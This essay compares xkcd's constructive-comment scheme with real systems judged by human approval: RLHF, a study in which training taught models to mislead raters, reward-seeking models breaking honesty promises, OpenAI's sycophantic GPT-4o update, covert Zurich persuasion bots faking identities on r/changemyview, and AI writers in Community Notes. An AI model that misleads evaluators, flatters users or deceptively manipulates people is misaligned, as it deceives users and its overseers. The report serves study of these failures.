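One of Eden's readers suggested that spammers might be posting harmless comments first because some filters learn to trust a source whose earlier comments got through. Another wrote, with a winking face, that we seem to be "getting closer to the reality of xkcd.com/810/". The bots' comments sound like part of a discussion, but Eden found "very little semantic content" in them, so they fall short of the helpful comments Cueball was hoping for.

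On the social network Lemmy, under a news story about bots beating humans at CAPTCHAs, a user called Greenskye doubted that Cueball's system would produce constructive comments even if the raters were honest. Greenskye didn't name the comic but described the system closely. Greenskye argued that people say they want constructive comments but vote for whatever immediately appeals to them, and that they would also mark down constructive comments from the other political side until the site split into camps.

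## What happened when machines were judged by people's approval

In several real systems, as in Cueball's test, a program writes something and the result is judged by whether people approve of it. The comparison is this report's own; the researchers and companies involved were not discussing the comic.

### Training a chatbot on ratings

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach many chatbots how to behave. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, on many of these choices to predict which answer a rater would pick. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

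The usual formula gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so a wrong answer that people like gets a high score.

Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it to train a chatbot, with hired workers choosing between two replies at a time. A spammer who trained bots on Cueball's ratings would do much the same, except that Cueball's users would rate comments for free.

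Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, checked whether such training improves answers or only makes people approve of them. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid raters, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

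For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that their raters also relied mostly on simple tests.

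| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after training | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

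The raters' comments help explain this. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

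Cueball could fairly object to the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the raters were skimming. The models were also small, even for 2024. But people who rate comments on a website probably spend less than three minutes on each. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the trouble came from rewarding approval. This is direct evidence against Cueball's premise that ratings show which comments are constructive, and it means that a bot can pass without writing constructive comments.

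A bot may also write good comments only while the scoring rewards them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that used an automated grader and no safety training. They then trained copies on invented documents about what the grader rewarded. When the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, a late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time. When they described it as rewarding honesty, that version broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

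### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what pleased them at the expense of what was true or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

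OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought the update's changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. It also suspected that changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data had contributed.

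Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the version based on the users' response, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call."

Wen's raters had little time and judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, whereas ChatGPT's users rated their own conversations and probably did like the answers they gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI also wanted the answers to be good for users, which the button didn't measure. Cueball's buttons are a little better because "Constructive" refers to something other than the rater's pleasure, though people can still press it simply because a comment pleases them.

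In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings suit advice about printers, but they may not help when someone asks whether to quit a job or confront a relative, because that person could stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees.

OpenAI recognised the problem during the weekend after the release, when it was monitoring user feedback among other things. User ratings had helped to cause the fault, but ratings from many people over those two days may also have helped to reveal it.

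### Secret bots on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose view changes can award the responsible commenter a "delta". This resembles Cueball's system, but changing someone's view is more demanding than writing a constructive comment. In April 2025, when the forum had 3.8 million users, its moderators told them that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI bots among them (Ho, 2025).

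The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, according to Willison (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. In a Reddit message quoted in Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the researchers wrote that the comments had earned 137 deltas and over 20,000 upvotes. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. A draft of the study, described in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, reported that the bots were three to six times more persuasive than human commenters, as measured by deltas.

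Some of that success depended on lies, though the published counts don't show how much. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second 404 Media article, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, reports that the researchers also had a separate AI search people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

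The moderators didn't notice the experiment and learned of it only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators wrote, "We think this was wrong," and described it as "psychological manipulation". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company said it was making formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers dropped the study.

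The bots met Cueball's standard, since people read their comments, liked them and reported changing their minds. Yet nobody who ran the forum considered this a success, which is strong evidence against the premise that the people running a site don't care who writes its comments. A delta records only that a comment changed someone's view, which a bot posing as an assault survivor can do as well as a real survivor.

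However, the moderators objected to an experiment without consent, false identities, the search through people's histories, and the use of AI. We can't tell from their anger how the forum would have treated a bot that admitted to being one and simply argued well.

### AI writers in Community Notes

On the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers in the Community Notes program write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI programs. Raters see a label on these notes saying that a program wrote them, and only humans can rate notes.

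A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation at the core of the scoring:

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, and *i*ₙ is the note's own score. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm infers this viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice it closely matches left–right politics. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is high enough.

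Suppose that μ is 0.5, that everyone is equally generous, and that raters on the right have a viewpoint of +1 and those on the left −1. Ninety people on the right rate a note helpful, and ten on the left rate it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the equation explains these ratings perfectly with *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0, so the note gets no credit. Another note averages only 0.8, but it does so on both sides, and its *i*ₙ is 0.3. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

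This partly addresses Greenskye's worry that users would vote down constructive comments from the other side. It also hinders a spammer whose bots all vote the same way, because the algorithm would treat them as one more faction. The spammer would need accounts that had built up opposing voting records. However, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) lists manipulation by biased raters as a known weakness.

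X also keeps testing AI writers after admitting them. The number of notes an AI writer may post each day depends on its recent hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters accepted minus the number they rejected, divided by the total. An AI writer with 15 acceptances and 5 rejections in 100 notes has a hit rate of 10% and may post 50 notes a day. At 20% it may post 500. One that built a good record and then started posting adverts would soon lose most of its allowance, though it could do some damage first.

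The AI writers have done very well under these rules. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built the largest of them for X and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using only 22% of the ratings. It had nearly four times as many notes shown per rating as all other writers combined, human and AI. The daily number of notes shown rose by 86% from September 2025 to September 2026.

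Some of that efficiency comes from abandoning notes early. One part of the program predicts whether raters will accept a draft, and another checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This is a sensible response to a shortage of raters. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the first seven months, found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still had no verdict, some because they had too few ratings and others because only one side liked them.

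R Street also found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The AI advantage is real but much smaller when both kinds of writer cover the same posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from its own AI writer, which ran for three months, with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the human notes had usually arrived first and collected more ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average. Among people who rated both kinds of note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

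Raters praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, but didn't always find them constructive. When they found fault, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6% of the time), but were much more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because it had corrected a joke. R Street also found this to be the top complaint, and gives the example of a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke.

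Human raters miss some errors. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) applied an automated check to health notes that people had rated helpful, and 14.0% failed on correctness. Typically the cited source didn't support the claim, or the writer had misread or overstated it. Li and colleagues had warned that AI models trained to earn high ratings might learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong. X has since trained one of its writing models on what people previously found helpful. It also has a filter that compares certain notes with screenshots of their sources, which should catch some of these errors before raters see them.

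Raters also reject accurate notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Users submitted fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because the raters couldn't agree, DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. The rule requiring agreement stops a faction from promoting its own notes, but it also lets a faction block corrections it dislikes.

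Even a rejected note can do harm, because somebody has to read it to reject it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that MSNBC's new video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz posted a now-deleted tweet based on it. Cueball's raters would also have to read the bad comments.

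Still, Community Notes is the best evidence in Cueball's favour. Raters knew that programs had written these notes and approved them anyway, so on a site that wants short factual corrections, most people seem not to mind who writes them. Human writers didn't leave at first, and R Street found that they kept producing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to early 2026. But in the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Volunteers might reasonably wonder what is left to do, but there is plenty for now, since in June 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI proposal.

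DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. In the comic, by contrast, Cueball gets helpful comments from spammers, who want something else. So Community Notes has tested whether bots can write notes that raters of differing views approve, but it has barely tested what happens when a bot's owner wants to slip in material that serves their own ends. R Street worries that a few large operators could give the notes a consistent slant. The scoring rule should catch a slant that divides left from right, but it has no particular defence against one that neither side would notice, such as a habit of citing the same company's products.
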